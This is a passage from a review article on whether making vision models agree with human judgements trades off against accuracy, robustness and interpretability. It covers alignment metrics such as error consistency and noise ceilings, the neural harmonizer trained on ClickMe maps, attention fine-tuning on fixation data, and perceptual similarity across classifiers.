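# Trade-offs between accuracy, interpretability and robustness in human-aligned vision models

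## What is measured, and what counts as a trade-off

A human-aligned vision model is a computer vision system that agrees with people, on some stated measure, about what images show or how alike they look. Cognitive scientists want such models to help explain human vision, and engineers hope they will make fewer and less strange errors. High accuracy does not guarantee this agreement. A network can name the objects in photographs about as well as a person but make its mistakes on different photographs, or recognise a car by the road behind it. Researchers have therefore asked what happens to a model's accuracy, its robustness on altered or unfamiliar images, and people's ability to understand it when its judgements become more like those of people. Their answers differ, partly because they use the same terms for different measurements.

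### Classifiers and their representations

An image classifier takes the pixel values of an image and computes a score for each category on a fixed list. Its accuracy is the share of test images on which the correct category gets the highest score. The list usually comes from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs from the web. According to *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023), the version in common use has 1,000 categories, about 1.28 million training images and 50,000 validation images. Researchers report accuracy on the validation images because the organisers never released the test labels.

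Between the pixels and the scores, the network computes a series of lists of numbers. Each list is a representation of the image and works like a set of coordinates, with similar images close together. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, compute the similarity of two images by multiplying the matching entries of their lists and adding up the products. Two networks can give the same labels and still arrange the images quite differently in these coordinates.

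Foundation models such as CLIP and DINOv2 are large networks that learn from broad collections of images and are then used for many tasks. Two common ways to adapt one to a new task are linear probing and fine-tuning. A linear probe leaves the network frozen and trains only a final layer, which computes weighted sums of the entries in the representation, so it tests what can easily be read from the existing representation. Fine-tuning continues to train the network's own weights. The choice of method can change which models appear more accurate. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025) surveyed 326 image classifiers and compared ordinary supervised models with self-supervised models, which first learn from unlabelled images. With linear probes, the self-supervised models averaged 0.75 accuracy on ImageNet, against 0.81 for the supervised models. With full fine-tuning, in a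 somewhat different set of models, the self-supervised models averaged 0.84 against 0.81.

### What the alignment measures ask of people

In the odd-one-out task, people see three images and pick the one least like the other two. THINGS, the dataset that Muttenthaler and colleagues use, covers 1,854 objects with one picture each. To get a model's answer, the experimenter computes the similarity of each pair from the model's representations and takes the image outside the most similar pair as its choice. Random guessing would match the human choice one time in three. People mostly judge by meaning, so they will usually group a dog with a fish rather than with a chair, even if the two animals look little alike.

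Measures of perceptual similarity instead concern how alike images look. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues, 2026) uses a set of small image patches that people judged in two tasks. In one, they saw a reference patch and two distorted copies and chose the copy closer to the reference. In the other, they judged whether they could tell a distorted patch from the original. Other datasets include differences in layout or pose. A good score on these measures implies little about performance on the odd-one-out task, since a model may respond to blur and noise much as people do and still treat lizards as similar to plants.

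Feature-importance maps show which parts of an image are useful for recognising the object. In the ClickMe dataset, participants clicked on the parts they found informative, and the pooled clicks form a map. The model's counterpart is an attribution map, which estimates how much each part of the image influenced the model's output. The alignment score is the rank correlation between the two maps, divided by the agreement among people.

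Error consistency, which Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced for this purpose, concerns mistakes. People see an image for 200 milliseconds and choose one of 16 categories, and the model classifies the same images. The experimenter keeps only whether each answer was right or wrong, and calculates

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

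Suppose a person classifies 70 of 100 images correctly and a model classifies 80 correctly. If their errors were independent, they would match (both right or both wrong) on 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 62% of images. If they actually match on 76%, κ is (0.76 − 0.62) / (1 − 0.62), or about 0.37. A κ of 0 means they agree no more than expected by chance, and 1 means they fail on exactly the same images. Geirhos and colleagues treat similar errors as necessary but not sufficient evidence of a similar strategy. In their tests on outline drawings and on images with conflicting cues, κ between standard networks and people was close to zero, although the networks agreed with one another more than people did.

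κ still depends on accuracy after the correction for chance. Suppose the same person gets 70 images out of 100 right and a model gets 95. If the model's five errors all fall on images the person also got wrong, the two match on 75 images, while chance alone would give 68. The highest possible κ is therefore 0.07 / 0.32, or about 0.22. With a perfect model, κ is zero. As a model's accuracy rises further above people's, its highest possible κ falls, whatever its strategy. Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, recommend choosing images that people get right half the time, because κ can then be read as the share of a person's right-or-wrong outcomes that the model would have had to copy, regardless of the model's own accuracy.

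Error consistency also does not account for which wrong answer an observer gave. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026) adds a second score that measures how often two observers choose the same wrong category when both are wrong. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) takes the most common human answer as the target and reports accuracy against the true category separately. The two scores diverged on silhouettes, which is a good reason never to use accuracy as a measure of alignment.

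Researchers measure shape bias with images whose shape and texture conflict, such as the outline of a cat filled with elephant skin. Shape bias is the share of shape answers among all answers that match either the shape or the texture. When people name the objects in these images, their shape bias is about 0.96. The calculation leaves out answers that match neither cue. Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* that a model can therefore score high by getting a few shapes right, even if nearly all its other answers match neither cue. On their 1,200 images, 18 shape answers, 2 texture answers and 1,180 that match neither would give a shape bias of 0.90.

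### The noise ceiling

Because people disagree with each other, a model's agreement with them is better judged against the noise ceiling, which is the level of agreement among people themselves, than against perfect agreement. Muttenthaler and colleagues calculate this ceiling for a set of odd-one-out judgements by holding out one person at a time and checking whether that person's choice matches the majority of the rest.

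Suppose five people judge ten triplets. On six triplets all five choose the same image, so each held-out person matches the others and agreement is 100%. On the other four the vote splits four to one. Each of the four matches the majority of the rest and the dissenter does not, so agreement is 80%. The ceiling is the average agreement, (6 × 1.0 + 4 × 0.8) / 10 = 0.92. A model that agrees with the majority on 69% of such triplets has reached 75% of the ceiling. But guessing would match the majority on 33% of triplets, and the model has covered only about 61% of the distance between guessing and the ceiling. Both figures are legitimate, so a reader needs to know which one a paper reports.

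A model can score above the ceiling. In this example, one that always gave the majority answer would score 100%, eight points above it. Muttenthaler and colleagues' fine-tuned models exceeded the ceiling on triplets from broadly different categories, scoring between 65.7% and 68.6% where human agreement was 61.9%. This means only that such models track the average person's judgments better than one individual does.

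Each measure has its own reference value, so a raw score of 0.4 may be poor on one test and close to human on another. The reference value is 83% for the choice between two distorted patches and 1 by construction for the ClickMe score. For error consistency between people, Wolff and colleagues give an average of 0.43, while Chang Ortega and colleagues cite about 0.39. The value also varies with the images used for a single measure. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* found that agreement between people differed markedly with the degree of distortion.

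Sampling error is a separate and serious problem for claims about trade-offs. Klein and colleagues simulated pairs of observers and found that even with 400 images, the 95% confidence interval on κ is about 0.2 wide, roughly the size of the gap between people and machines in an influential benchmark. When they reanalysed published results, the general gap between people and machines remained, but many of the reported differences between models were not statistically significant.

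### Robustness and interpretability

Robustness covers at least three properties, which Hesse and colleagues measure separately. Adversarial robustness is accuracy on images with small perturbations computed to cause errors. Robustness to common corruptions is accuracy on images with damage that wasn't designed to fool the model, such as JPEG compression or a change of contrast. Under distribution shift, the test images differ systematically from the training images, for instance sketches when the model learned from photographs. Across the 326 models, adversarial robustness had no statistically significant correlation with either of the other two, so calling a model "robust" is uninformative unless the property is named. Dataset names can also mislead. The "A" in ImageNet-A stands for "adversarial", but the dataset contains natural photographs that models tend to misclassify, with no computed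 perturbation, so it belongs with distribution shift.

Robustness can also appear to rise or fall depending on whether a paper reports accuracy on the difficult images or divides that figure by accuracy on ordinary ones. Hesse and colleagues used the divided score to compare 11 standard models with versions trained on adversarial images. The average score under distribution shift was 0.60 for the standard models and 0.63 for the adversarially trained ones, which was not a statistically significant difference, while ordinary accuracy fell from 0.82 to 0.74. Multiplying these averages gives a rough accuracy on the difficult images of 0.49 for the standard models and 0.47 for the adversarially trained ones, a slight loss instead of a slight gain.

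"Interpretability" is an even looser term. Sometimes it means that an explanation of a model's decision resembles the one a person would give, which researchers can test by comparing it with ClickMe maps. Sometimes it means that the explanation is faithful, so it correctly identifies what drove the model's output. The natural test of faithfulness is to cover the region that the explanation marks as important and see whether the score drops, which requires no human map. Sometimes it means feature interpretability, or how well people can say or predict what one internal feature of the network responds to. An experimenter might test this by showing people images that strongly activate the feature and asking them to pick out another image that will.

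Success on one of these does not guarantee success on the others. If a model relies on the background, a map of its decision that looks right to a person will be unfaithful. Hesse and colleagues found a likely example. Earlier work had found that certain networks trained without labels produce attention maps (which show the image regions the network weights most) that closely follow the outlines of objects. Yet in the survey, models trained without labels and tested by linear probe relied on the object less than supervised models did, with an object-focus score of 0.88 against 0.93. Hesse and colleagues infer that attention maps may not be reliable explanations, even when they look sensible.

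### Comparing models and changing them

Researchers look for trade-offs in two ways. In a cross-model design, they measure two properties of many existing models and check whether the models that do better on one do worse on the other. Fel and colleagues did this with 84 classifiers in 2022. In an interventional design, they change one thing about a single model and measure both properties before and after.

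Comparing existing models is an easy way to survey many of them, but they differ in many respects at once. Chang Ortega and colleagues make this complaint about the long debate over generative models, which learn what images look like, and discriminative models, which learn only to tell categories apart. The two kinds usually also differ in architecture, size and training data. Imagen, a text-to-image generator that researchers had repurposed as a classifier, shows how such comparisons can mislead. It had the highest error consistency on record, 0.31, and its generative training seemed a plausible cause. Wolff and colleagues noticed that Imagen also shrinks its input to 64 × 64 pixels, which removes fine detail. When they shrank the test images in the same way for an ordinary discriminative classifier, without retraining it, its error consistency rose from 0.28 to 0.35, so the resizing was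 enough to produce the advantage.

The same experiment illustrates the interventional design. Replacing the resizing with a well-chosen blur raised the classifier's error consistency to 0.37 and its shape bias from 0.60 to 0.96, but lowered its accuracy across the benchmark's altered images from 0.78 to 0.72. The network's weights stayed the same, so the blur caused all of these changes. Chang Ortega and colleagues instead vary a single training coefficient, which balances generative against discriminative learning, and keep architecture, scale and data fixed. Muttenthaler and colleagues fine-tune existing models on simulated human judgements and test them before and after. Because fine-tuning adds extra training as well as human information, it requires a control model that gets the extra training without the human information.

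An invented example shows how much the two designs can differ. Four classifiers, A to D, come out in successive years, each trained for longer on ImageNet labels than the one before. The longer training raises accuracy but also makes the models separate images that people would group together. Alignment here is the percentage of odd-one-out choices that match the human majority. Researchers then fine-tune all four models on human similarity judgements.

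| Model | Accuracy before (%) | Alignment before (%) | Accuracy after (%) | Alignment after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 58 | 72 | 64 |
| B | 75 | 56 | 77 | 62 |
| C | 80 | 49 | 82 | 55 |
| D | 85 | 47 | 87 | 53 |

The fine-tuning raises every model's alignment by six points and its accuracy by two. Before it, the correlation between accuracy and alignment across the four models is −0.97, and a line fitted through them would predict that six more points of alignment lower accuracy by about seven points. The joint gain does not show in the correlation afterwards either, which is still −0.97 among the four new models and −0.70 across all eight. The correlation reflects differences in how long the models were trained, whereas the fine-tuning acts on something else.

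One model dominates another if it is at least as good on both properties and better on at least one. The Pareto frontier is the set of tested models that no other tested model dominates. In the example, all four original models are on the frontier, because each increase in accuracy comes with a decrease in alignment. A fifth model with 74% accuracy and 54% alignment would not be on it, because B is better on both. After the fine-tuning, the frontier consists of only the four new models. The first frontier was therefore not the limit of what is possible, since a few weeks' work was enough to move it.

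Such reversals occur in real data, in both directions. Across the 326 models of Hesse and colleagues, accuracy and adversarial robustness rise together, which suggests no conflict between them. In the 11 matched pairs, however, adversarial training raised adversarial robustness from 0.12 to 0.52 and lowered accuracy by eight points. *Post-mortem on a deep learning contest* (2021) describes a related effect, Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within groups reverses when the groups are pooled. It found that the relation between test accuracy and certain statistics of a network's weights had one direction among networks of equal depth and the opposite direction when networks of all depths were plotted together.

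A correlation across models therefore describes the models that people happened to build. To show that a trade-off is unavoidable, one would have to rule out every better model, including those nobody has tried. That takes an argument from the task or from the definition of the measure, such as the frontier that Wolff and colleagues calculate for error consistency. Interventions are limited evidence too. The blur lowered accuracy by six points because it removed detail that the classifier could use, and another way to reach the same alignment might reduce accuracy less. An intervention that raises both alignment and accuracy refutes the claim that more alignment always lowers accuracy, at least for that measure and those models. But those models may have been well short of the best attainable, so further gains in alignment could still lower accuracy.

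## Teaching classifiers to use the image regions people use

The claim that vision models become less human-like as they become more accurate owes much to *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* (Fel, Felipe and colleagues, 2022). The paper measured alignment as the agreement between models' and people's feature-importance maps, which mark the parts of an image that matter. Across 84 existing classifiers, alignment fell as accuracy rose beyond a certain point. Training four networks on the human maps raised both alignment and accuracy.

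### Where the human maps come from

The maps come from two online games. In Clicktionary, one player marks the parts of a photograph that seem most useful for recognising the object. The marked parts appear on a blank canvas to a second player, who tries to name the object as quickly as possible. ClickMe works the same way, except that the second player is VGG16, an older convolutional network (one that applies the same small filters across the whole image). In both games, the importance of a pixel is the probability that a participant clicked it. Clicktionary covers 200 ImageNet photographs and ClickMe covers 196,499, though Fel and colleagues consider the Clicktionary maps more reliable. ClickMe players may learn to click on what VGG16 recognises, in which case the human maps would partly reflect the features VGG16 uses.

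People mostly click on the faces of animals and, for tools and other objects, on the functional parts, such as the blade of a shovel. These clicks record what people believe is informative, which could differ from what they rely on, but the beliefs seem reasonably good. *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) reports that the clicked regions help people classify objects significantly more than regions that merely stand out visually.

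Fel and colleagues computed a comparable map for each network from its gradient, which measures how strongly the category score would respond to a tiny change in each pixel. They chose this method because it works identically on all 84 networks and has no settings to tune. They divided each network's rank correlation with the human maps by the agreement among people. To measure that agreement, they split the participants into two random halves 1,000 times and correlated the maps of the halves, which gave an average correlation of 0.66.

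### Agreement across 84 networks

Most of the 84 networks were convolutional networks trained only on ImageNet. The others included networks trained on extra data, self-supervised networks, networks trained to withstand noise or adversarial perturbations, and vision transformers (ViTs), which cut an image into patches and compute how much each patch should draw on every other.

DenseNet121, a convolutional network of moderate accuracy, scored highest, at 38% of the human level, or a raw correlation of about 0.25. ConvNeXt, the most accurate model at 85.8%, scored 22%, as did BagNet33, which classifies images from small local patches and reaches only 63% accuracy. Among the best-aligned models at each level of accuracy, agreement first rises and then falls as accuracy increases. The trade-off that Fel and colleagues describe is the falling part of this Pareto frontier.

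All of these scores are low, and only 42 of the 84 networks beat a simple control. Fel and colleagues used the average ClickMe map as the prediction for every image. This map is a blob near the centre, because photographers tend to put the object in the middle of the picture. For the other 42 networks, the gradient was no better than the average map at predicting what people find important. Differences among those networks are therefore weak evidence about how human-like their strategies are.

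Gradients may also be an unfair way to compare newer designs with older ones. They are noisy from pixel to pixel, and a network that cuts the image into patches could produce a noisier map than an older convolutional network even if both relied on the same parts of the object. Fel and colleagues partly addressed this by shrinking the maps by factors of 4 and 16, which averages out fine noise, and found that the trade-off remained at both scales.

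Fel and colleagues suggest two possible causes for the decline. The most accurate networks may have found useful evidence that people miss, or they may have learned shortcuts that work only on ImageNet, such as a background that usually accompanies one category. The researchers consider the second explanation at least as likely, because many ImageNet labels are wrong or incomplete, and a network that predicts a doubtful label "correctly" has not necessarily recognized the image better than a person would.

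A 2025 paper by Linsley and colleagues is relevant to the problem of the labels. They tested hundreds of networks from a public library, smoothed the gradients, and measured accuracy on a relabelled version of ImageNet that allows several correct labels per image. Five people had also taken this test over the course of a year. About 30% of the networks performed within the human range, and four did better than people. Agreement with the ClickMe maps rose with accuracy up to an adversarially trained ResNet, which captured about half of the variance in the human maps. Among more accurate networks, agreement dropped steeply.

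Incomplete labels alone therefore do not explain the decline. Shortcuts still could, because a watermark or a typical background also predicts the right category under the new labels, and Linsley and colleagues found accurate networks relying on such features. They also looked for design choices that might explain the differences, and found that training data and training method were related to agreement among the less accurate networks but not among the more accurate ones. The cause of the decline therefore remains open. The paper shares the ClickMe data and two authors, Drew Linsley and Thomas Serre, with the original, so it should count as an extension of that work rather than an independent replication.

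It is also unclear how much agreement on regions reveals about human-likeness in general. *How Aligned are Different Alignment Metrics?* (Ahlert, Klein et al., 2024) compared the scores of 42 models on many measures, including error consistency, odd-one-out choices and the prediction of activity in the visual cortex. The map-agreement score of Fel and colleagues did not correlate significantly with any of the others. This is limited evidence of independence, because the correction for multiple comparisons set a strict threshold of p < 0.0009. With 42 models, a correlation has to be roughly 0.5 or larger to pass it, so the test would have missed moderate correlations. Still, a decline in map agreement is no reason to assume a decline on another measure.

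### From regions to decisions

Two observers can consider the same regions important and still use them differently. To test this, Fel and colleagues recruited 199 people online for a rapid recognition experiment. The 200 greyscale photographs came from ten categories, five of animals (including border collies and great white sharks) and five of vehicles (including airliners and school buses). The researchers replaced most of each photograph with noise. The visible part started at the pixel that Clicktionary players had rated most important and grew outwards, covering from 1% to 100% of the important pixels. Participants saw an image for 400 milliseconds and had 550 milliseconds in total to decide whether it contained an animal, although an appendix gives the limit as 650.

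The networks classified the same images, and Fel and colleagues counted an answer as "animal" if the most probable of the 1,000 ImageNet categories was an animal. They plotted accuracy against the visible share of the object, after adjusting for how well each observer did on intact images. They measured alignment by how similar a network's curve was to the human curve. The closest match was again a weak classifier, BagNet33, and the more accurate networks tended to differ more from people. A standard ViT needed more of the object to be visible than people did before its answers became accurate.

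This third trade-off is not fully independent of the first two. The experiment reveals pixels in the order in which people rank them, so a network that relies on other parts of the image gets its evidence late and will have a different curve for that reason alone. But the measures overlap only partly. Across the ordinary networks, ClickMe scores had a correlation of 0.77 with Clicktionary scores and 0.51 with the decision test. The correlation between Clicktionary and the decision test was 0.21 and not significant.

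### The neural harmonizer

Fel and colleagues then asked whether a network could learn to use the same regions as people without losing accuracy. Their method, the neural harmonizer, adds a term to the quantity that training minimises, known as the loss:

L = λ₁ Σᵢ ‖ z(Pᵢ(g))⁺ − z(Pᵢ(φ))⁺ ‖ + L_class + λ₂ Σ θ²

Here g is the network's gradient map for an image and φ is the human map. The first term measures how far apart they are, in three steps.

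Pᵢ is level i of a Gaussian pyramid, a stack of copies of the map, each a blurred and shrunken version of the one before. People's clicks are not accurate to the pixel, but at the coarser levels a network incurs only a small penalty if its gradient peaks just beside the spot they clicked. It can therefore learn the right region without matching every detail.

The function z standardises each copy by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Otherwise, the network could reduce the distance by scaling all its gradients up or down without changing where they are largest. The superscript plus then sets negative values to zero, so only regions of above-average importance count.

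L_class is the ordinary classification loss, which penalises the network for giving the correct category a low probability. The last term is a standard penalty on large network weights θ. The coefficients λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between the terms.

A made-up example shows what the first term does. A photograph of a dog has four regions, the head, the body, the grass and the sky, with human importance values of 0.8, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2. After standardisation these become 1.63, 0, −0.82 and −0.82, so only the head is above zero. The network's gradient values for the same regions are 2, 4, 8 and 2, which become −0.82, 0, 1.63 and −0.82, so only the grass is above zero. With negative values set to zero, the distance between the two maps is √(1.63² + 1.63²), or about 2.3. Doubling every gradient would not change this distance. To reduce it, training has to change the weights so that the category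 score depends less on the grass and more on the head.

Fel and colleagues trained VGG16, ResNet50, EfficientNetB0 and a ViT in this way on the whole ImageNet training set. Images without a ClickMe map contributed only to the classification loss. The ViT's alignment rose from 28.7% to 72.6% of the human level, and its accuracy rose by about four points. VGG16 and ResNet50 also improved in both alignment and accuracy. EfficientNetB0 gained a lot of alignment but very little accuracy. Centre bias can't explain the ViT's score, since the central blob scored lower than DenseNet121, which reached 38%.

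It is less certain whether the human maps caused the gain in accuracy, because the control for the extra training is incomplete. Fel and colleagues checked that their training recipe without the harmonizer reproduced the published accuracy of ResNet50 and VGG16. They report no such check for the ViT, which improved the most, so part of its four-point gain could come from the recipe.

The harmonized networks were also far from the most accurate available. *Adversarial Alignment* (Linsley, Feng and colleagues, 2023) lists 14 of them, with accuracies between 69.3% and 78.6%. The ViT reached 75.7%, ten points below ConvNeXt in the original comparison. The harmonizer moved the Pareto frontier in the middle range of accuracy, but these results do not show that a network at 86% could match human maps without becoming less accurate. Fel and colleagues say they lacked the resources to harmonize the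 largest models, such as CLIP.

The same list includes two architectures at several settings of the loss weight λ, which allows a rough test of the effect of putting more weight on alignment. The architectures are ConvNeXt Tiny, a small version of ConvNeXt, and MaxViT Tiny, which combines convolutions with a transformer.

| Loss weight λ | ConvNeXt Tiny: accuracy (%) | ConvNeXt Tiny: alignment (%) | MaxViT Tiny: accuracy (%) | MaxViT Tiny: alignment (%) |
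|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.9 | 73.2 | 78.6 | 45.3 |
| 2 | 75.8 | 73.3 | 78.4 | 46.8 |
| 3 | 75.8 | 74.5 | – | – |
| 5 | 75.5 | 72.1 | 78.5 | 57.6 |
| 8 | 75.6 | 71.1 | – | – |
| 10 | 75.4 | 73.2 | 78.1 | 59.0 |

In MaxViT Tiny, raising the weight from 1 to 10 increased alignment by almost 14 points and lowered accuracy by half a point. ConvNeXt Tiny also lost half a point of accuracy, but its alignment did not improve, apparently because it had already plateaued at the lowest weight. With only one network per setting, a half-point difference could be chance. If it is real, harmonized networks still have a trade-off between accuracy and alignment, but it is much weaker than the comparison of existing models would suggest.

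### Does the harmonizer change more than the gradient?

The harmonizer trains a network's gradient maps to resemble ClickMe maps, and the main result is that they also do so on new images. In principle, a network could learn to produce such gradients and still recognise objects much as before, so the most important evidence comes from measures that the loss did not include.

One such measure, attention rollout, showed no benefit from harmonization. It combines the attention weights of all layers to estimate how much each patch contributed to the final representation. In an appendix, Fel and colleagues report that the ViT's rollout maps had a correlation with ClickMe of 0.38 when the network was harmonized and 0.393 when it was not. They conclude that the harmonizer changes how the network integrates information into a decision but not how it allocates attention. The results also raise a problem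 for the original comparison, because the ordinary ViT's attention maps agreed with people at least as well as DenseNet121's gradient maps did, while the same ViT's gradient maps scored 28.7%. Whether transformers are found to use different image regions from people therefore depends on the method, and only the gradient has been applied to all 84 networks.

Other measures are more favourable. Harmonized networks also agreed better with the Clicktionary maps, although the similarity of the two games makes this a modest test. The animal-detection experiment is a better test because it compares the network's answers with people's and needs no map from the network. The loss had no term for how accuracy should grow as more of the object becomes visible, yet the harmonized ViT's accuracy curve was much closer to the human one. Some of this probably arises because the experiment reveals human-preferred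 pixels first, but the network's behaviour did change along with its gradient.

*Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models* (Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2023) compared networks with recordings from neurons in two monkeys' inferotemporal cortex, an area involved in recognising objects. Across 135 ordinary networks, those with higher ImageNet accuracy tended to predict the neurons' responses less well. Six harmonized networks predicted them significantly better than the best ordinary network did. The experiment used only 14 images per monkey, and the electrodes were in regions selected for their response to faces, which ClickMe players also favour. It is still the clearest sign that human maps can improve a model on data of a different kind. The *Adversarial Alignment* paper reports that successful attacks on harmonized networks concentrate on the parts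 of an image people find important.

All of these results come from overlapping teams around Serre's laboratory at Brown University, and no independent group has yet been shown to obtain the same gains. Some ways of using the maps also don't work. *Learning what and where to attend* (2018), which introduced ClickMe, used the maps to train an attention module added to a ResNet-50. This improved both accuracy and agreement with people, and the full maps worked better than a control designed to test whether their detail mattered. Applying the maps directly to the features of an ordinary ResNet-50 did not improve performance. The later success with gradients suggests that the results depend a good deal on which part of the network's computation is trained to match the human data.

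### Fine-tuning attention on eye fixations

Fel and colleagues report no control in which networks trained on human maps from the wrong images. Such a control would separate the effect of the information in the maps from any general benefit of the extra term, such as a preference for compact regions near the centre. *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost* (Knights, 2026) includes this control, but its experiment differs from the harmonizer in almost every other respect.

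Knights took an already trained ViT and fine-tuned it on SALICON, a dataset that uses mouse data instead of eye-tracking to approximate where people look in photographs of everyday scenes. It has 10,000 training photographs and 5,000 validation photographs. Alignment here means agreement between the ViT's attention rollout and the human fixation map. Fixation data also differ in meaning from data on which regions help people name an object, since a person may look at something without finding it useful for naming.

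Training updated only the self-attention weights, about a third of the network. The loss had two equally weighted parts. One was the divergence between the attention rollout and the fixation map. The other was the squared difference between the network's final summary of the image and the original network's. A control network went through the same training with the fixation maps shuffled among the images, so the maps kept their average tendency towards the centre but no longer matched what was in each image.

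The network with the correct maps agreed better with human fixations than both the original and the control on all five of Knights's measures. Knights also tested for three habits of human viewing: preferring living things, preferring small objects to large ones, and concentrating on a few places. The first two rows of the table show differences in attention density, and the last shows the entropy of the attention map, which is lower when attention is more concentrated.

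| Measure | People | Original ViT | Shuffled maps | Correct maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animate minus inanimate | 0.077 | 0.021 | 0.025 | 0.029 |
| Small minus large objects | 0.030 | −0.007 | −0.0004 | 0.009 |
| Entropy (bits) | 14.99 | 15.42 | 15.41 | 15.38 |

Fine-tuning on the correct maps moved the model's attention closer to people's, but mostly by small amounts. It closed about 14% of the gap for attention to living things, 43% for attention to small objects and 10% for how concentrated attention was. Shuffled maps alone produced half of the shift for living things. Knights reports a large and highly significant increase in attention to living things, from 0.33 to 0.36, but attention to inanimate objects rose by almost the same amount, from 0.30 to 0.33, so the network mainly learned to attend more to both kinds of object. The result for small objects is more convincing, because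 the original ViT had the opposite preference to people and the fine-tuned one did not.

Fine-tuning did not detectably change the ViT's accuracy. Knights compared the original and fine-tuned networks using Bayes factors, which here measure how many times more probable the results are if the networks are equally accurate than if their accuracy differs. The factor was 222 on ImageNet, 243 on images with corruptions such as noise and fog, and 89 on ObjectNet, which shows objects from unusual angles and against unusual backgrounds. Bayes factors are a sensible choice because, with tens of thousands of test images, even a negligible difference in accuracy can be statistically significant. But the factor also grows with the number of images when the difference stays close to zero, so a factor of 222 does not mean that the networks are closer in accuracy than a factor of 89 would.

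The result was partly built into the design. The layer that turns the summary into a category was frozen, and half of the loss penalized any change to that summary. A network that left the summary unchanged would have given the same answers as before. The experiment shows that a ViT's attention can be redirected somewhat without changing its output much. It does not show that accuracy would survive a much larger shift towards human attention, and it produced no gain in accuracy comparable to the one Fel and colleagues reported.

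The same approach failed on a ResNet-50. Its ImageNet accuracy fell from 80.3% to 68.7%, and the correlation between its maps and human fixations fell from 0.39 to 0.11. Knights takes this to mean that transformers are particularly suited to the approach, because their attention weights are separate from the layers that store knowledge about objects, while a convolutional network has no equivalent part to adjust.

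The comparison cannot establish that, because the procedure changed along with the architecture. A ResNet has no attention weights, so Knights used Grad-CAM, which estimates important regions from one late layer and its gradients. Knights also trained only the last block of the network, halved the learning rate, and reduced the weight on the fixation term from 1 to 0.01. Alignment fell along with accuracy, even though the training was supposed to increase it. A trade-off would have improved alignment, so the loss of both suggests that the optimisation went wrong. Convolutional networks have also done well with other methods. The harmonized ResNet50 reached 77.2% accuracy with 45% alignment, and the harmonized ConvNeXt Tiny matched the ViT's alignment at about the same accuracy. These networks trained on ImageNet images and labels throughout, while Knights's ResNet was fine-tuned only on SALICON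 photographs.

In *EVA*, Pan, Yonekura and Kuniyoshi (2026) examined whether human-like gaze can emerge without any human data. They built a classifier that never sees the whole image in detail. It takes a few small glimpses in sequence, chooses each location itself, and is rewarded only for classifying the image correctly. They measured alignment by comparing its sequence of glimpses with human eye movements on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. Their main score subtracts what a model would get by always looking at the centre, which avoids the problem the central blob exposed in the ClickMe comparison.

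Pan and colleagues describe an "alignment tax", in which stronger image features raise accuracy but make the glimpses less human-like. Two stripped-down versions of their model fit this description. The one without a convolutional feature extractor had 62.4% accuracy and an alignment score of 0.057, and the one with only the extractor had 70.0% and −0.023. The full model, which adds mechanisms that control how widely it explores and how much each glimpse affects its decision, beat both versions on both measures, with 79.8% and 0.064. A variant with a different, pretrained extractor had a higher alignment score of 0.080 but a lower accuracy of 76.1%. There may still be a trade-off between these last two models, but they differ in both extractor and pretraining, and all of the alignment scores are barely above what a model would get by always looking at the centre.

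### Do people understand these models better?

Researchers often justify this kind of training by saying it makes models easier to interpret. Knights argues that if a model's attention has the same biases as human attention, people can understand its attention maps through familiar psychological concepts. Knights infers this from the resemblance, since the study did not test whether people could predict the model's answers, explain its mistakes or notice when it was relying on the wrong thing, with or without the fine-tuning. A more human-like map is also not necessarily more faithful to how the model reaches its answers.

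There is reason to doubt that more human-like maps are enough to make models understandable. Fel's doctoral thesis, *Sparks of Explainability* (2024), reports that attribution maps did little to help users understand models. The maps were good enough for spotting a simple bias but failed in complex cases. Fel considers two explanations. The maps may show only where a model looks and not what it sees there, or the models may reason too differently from people for any map to make sense. The harmonizer is his response to the second. If he is right, people should find a harmonized network easier to predict than an ordinary one of equal accuracy. The 2022 experiments did not test this, since they measured only accuracy and agreement with human regions. In later tests with people, a model's agreement with human regions did not predict how interpretable its individual features were.

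## Agreement with human perceptual similarity as accuracy rises

In this section, alignment means agreement with people about how similar two images look. Engineers who compress, restore or generate images need to measure this similarity automatically. Formulas that compare pixels do this poorly, and since 2018 a common alternative has been to compare the representations that an ImageNet classifier computes for the two images. The usual classifiers, such as AlexNet and VGG, are old and inaccurate. In *Do better ImageNet classifiers assess perceptual similarity better?*, Kumar, Houlsby and colleagues (2022) tested more accurate ones and found that, beyond a modest level of accuracy, more accurate classifiers agree less with people's judgments of similarity.

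### An inverted U across 722 classifiers

The test is BAPPS, a dataset of human choices between two altered copies of a reference patch. The 64 × 64 pixel patches come from photographs. Some alterations are traditional distortions such as noise, blur, small shifts and compression. Others come from neural networks or from real algorithms, such as those that remove blur or add colour. All the alterations leave the content of the patch intact.

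To get a network's answer, Kumar and colleagues compute its distance from the reference to each copy:

d(x, x′) = Σₗ (1 / HₗWₗ) Σₕ,𝓌 ‖ yₗ(h, w) − y′ₗ(h, w) ‖²

Here yₗ(h, w) is the normalised list of numbers that layer l computes for position (h, w) in patch x, and y′ₗ(h, w) is the same for patch x′. Hₗ and Wₗ are the height and width of the layer's grid of positions. The formula averages the squared differences over all positions and sums the results across several layers. The network's choice is the copy with the smaller distance, and its Perceptual Score is the average percentage of raters who made the same choice. If four of five raters chose copy A, a network scores 80 for choosing A and 20 for choosing B.

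The useful range of this score is narrow, with only about ten points between an untrained network and people. Guessing scores 50, but an untrained network with random weights scores 64.3, slightly more than the best pixel-based formula. AlexNet scores 68.9. Kumar and colleagues put the human level at 73.9. This is lower than the 83% that Chang Ortega and colleagues use for this kind of choice, probably because people disagree more about the outputs of real algorithms.

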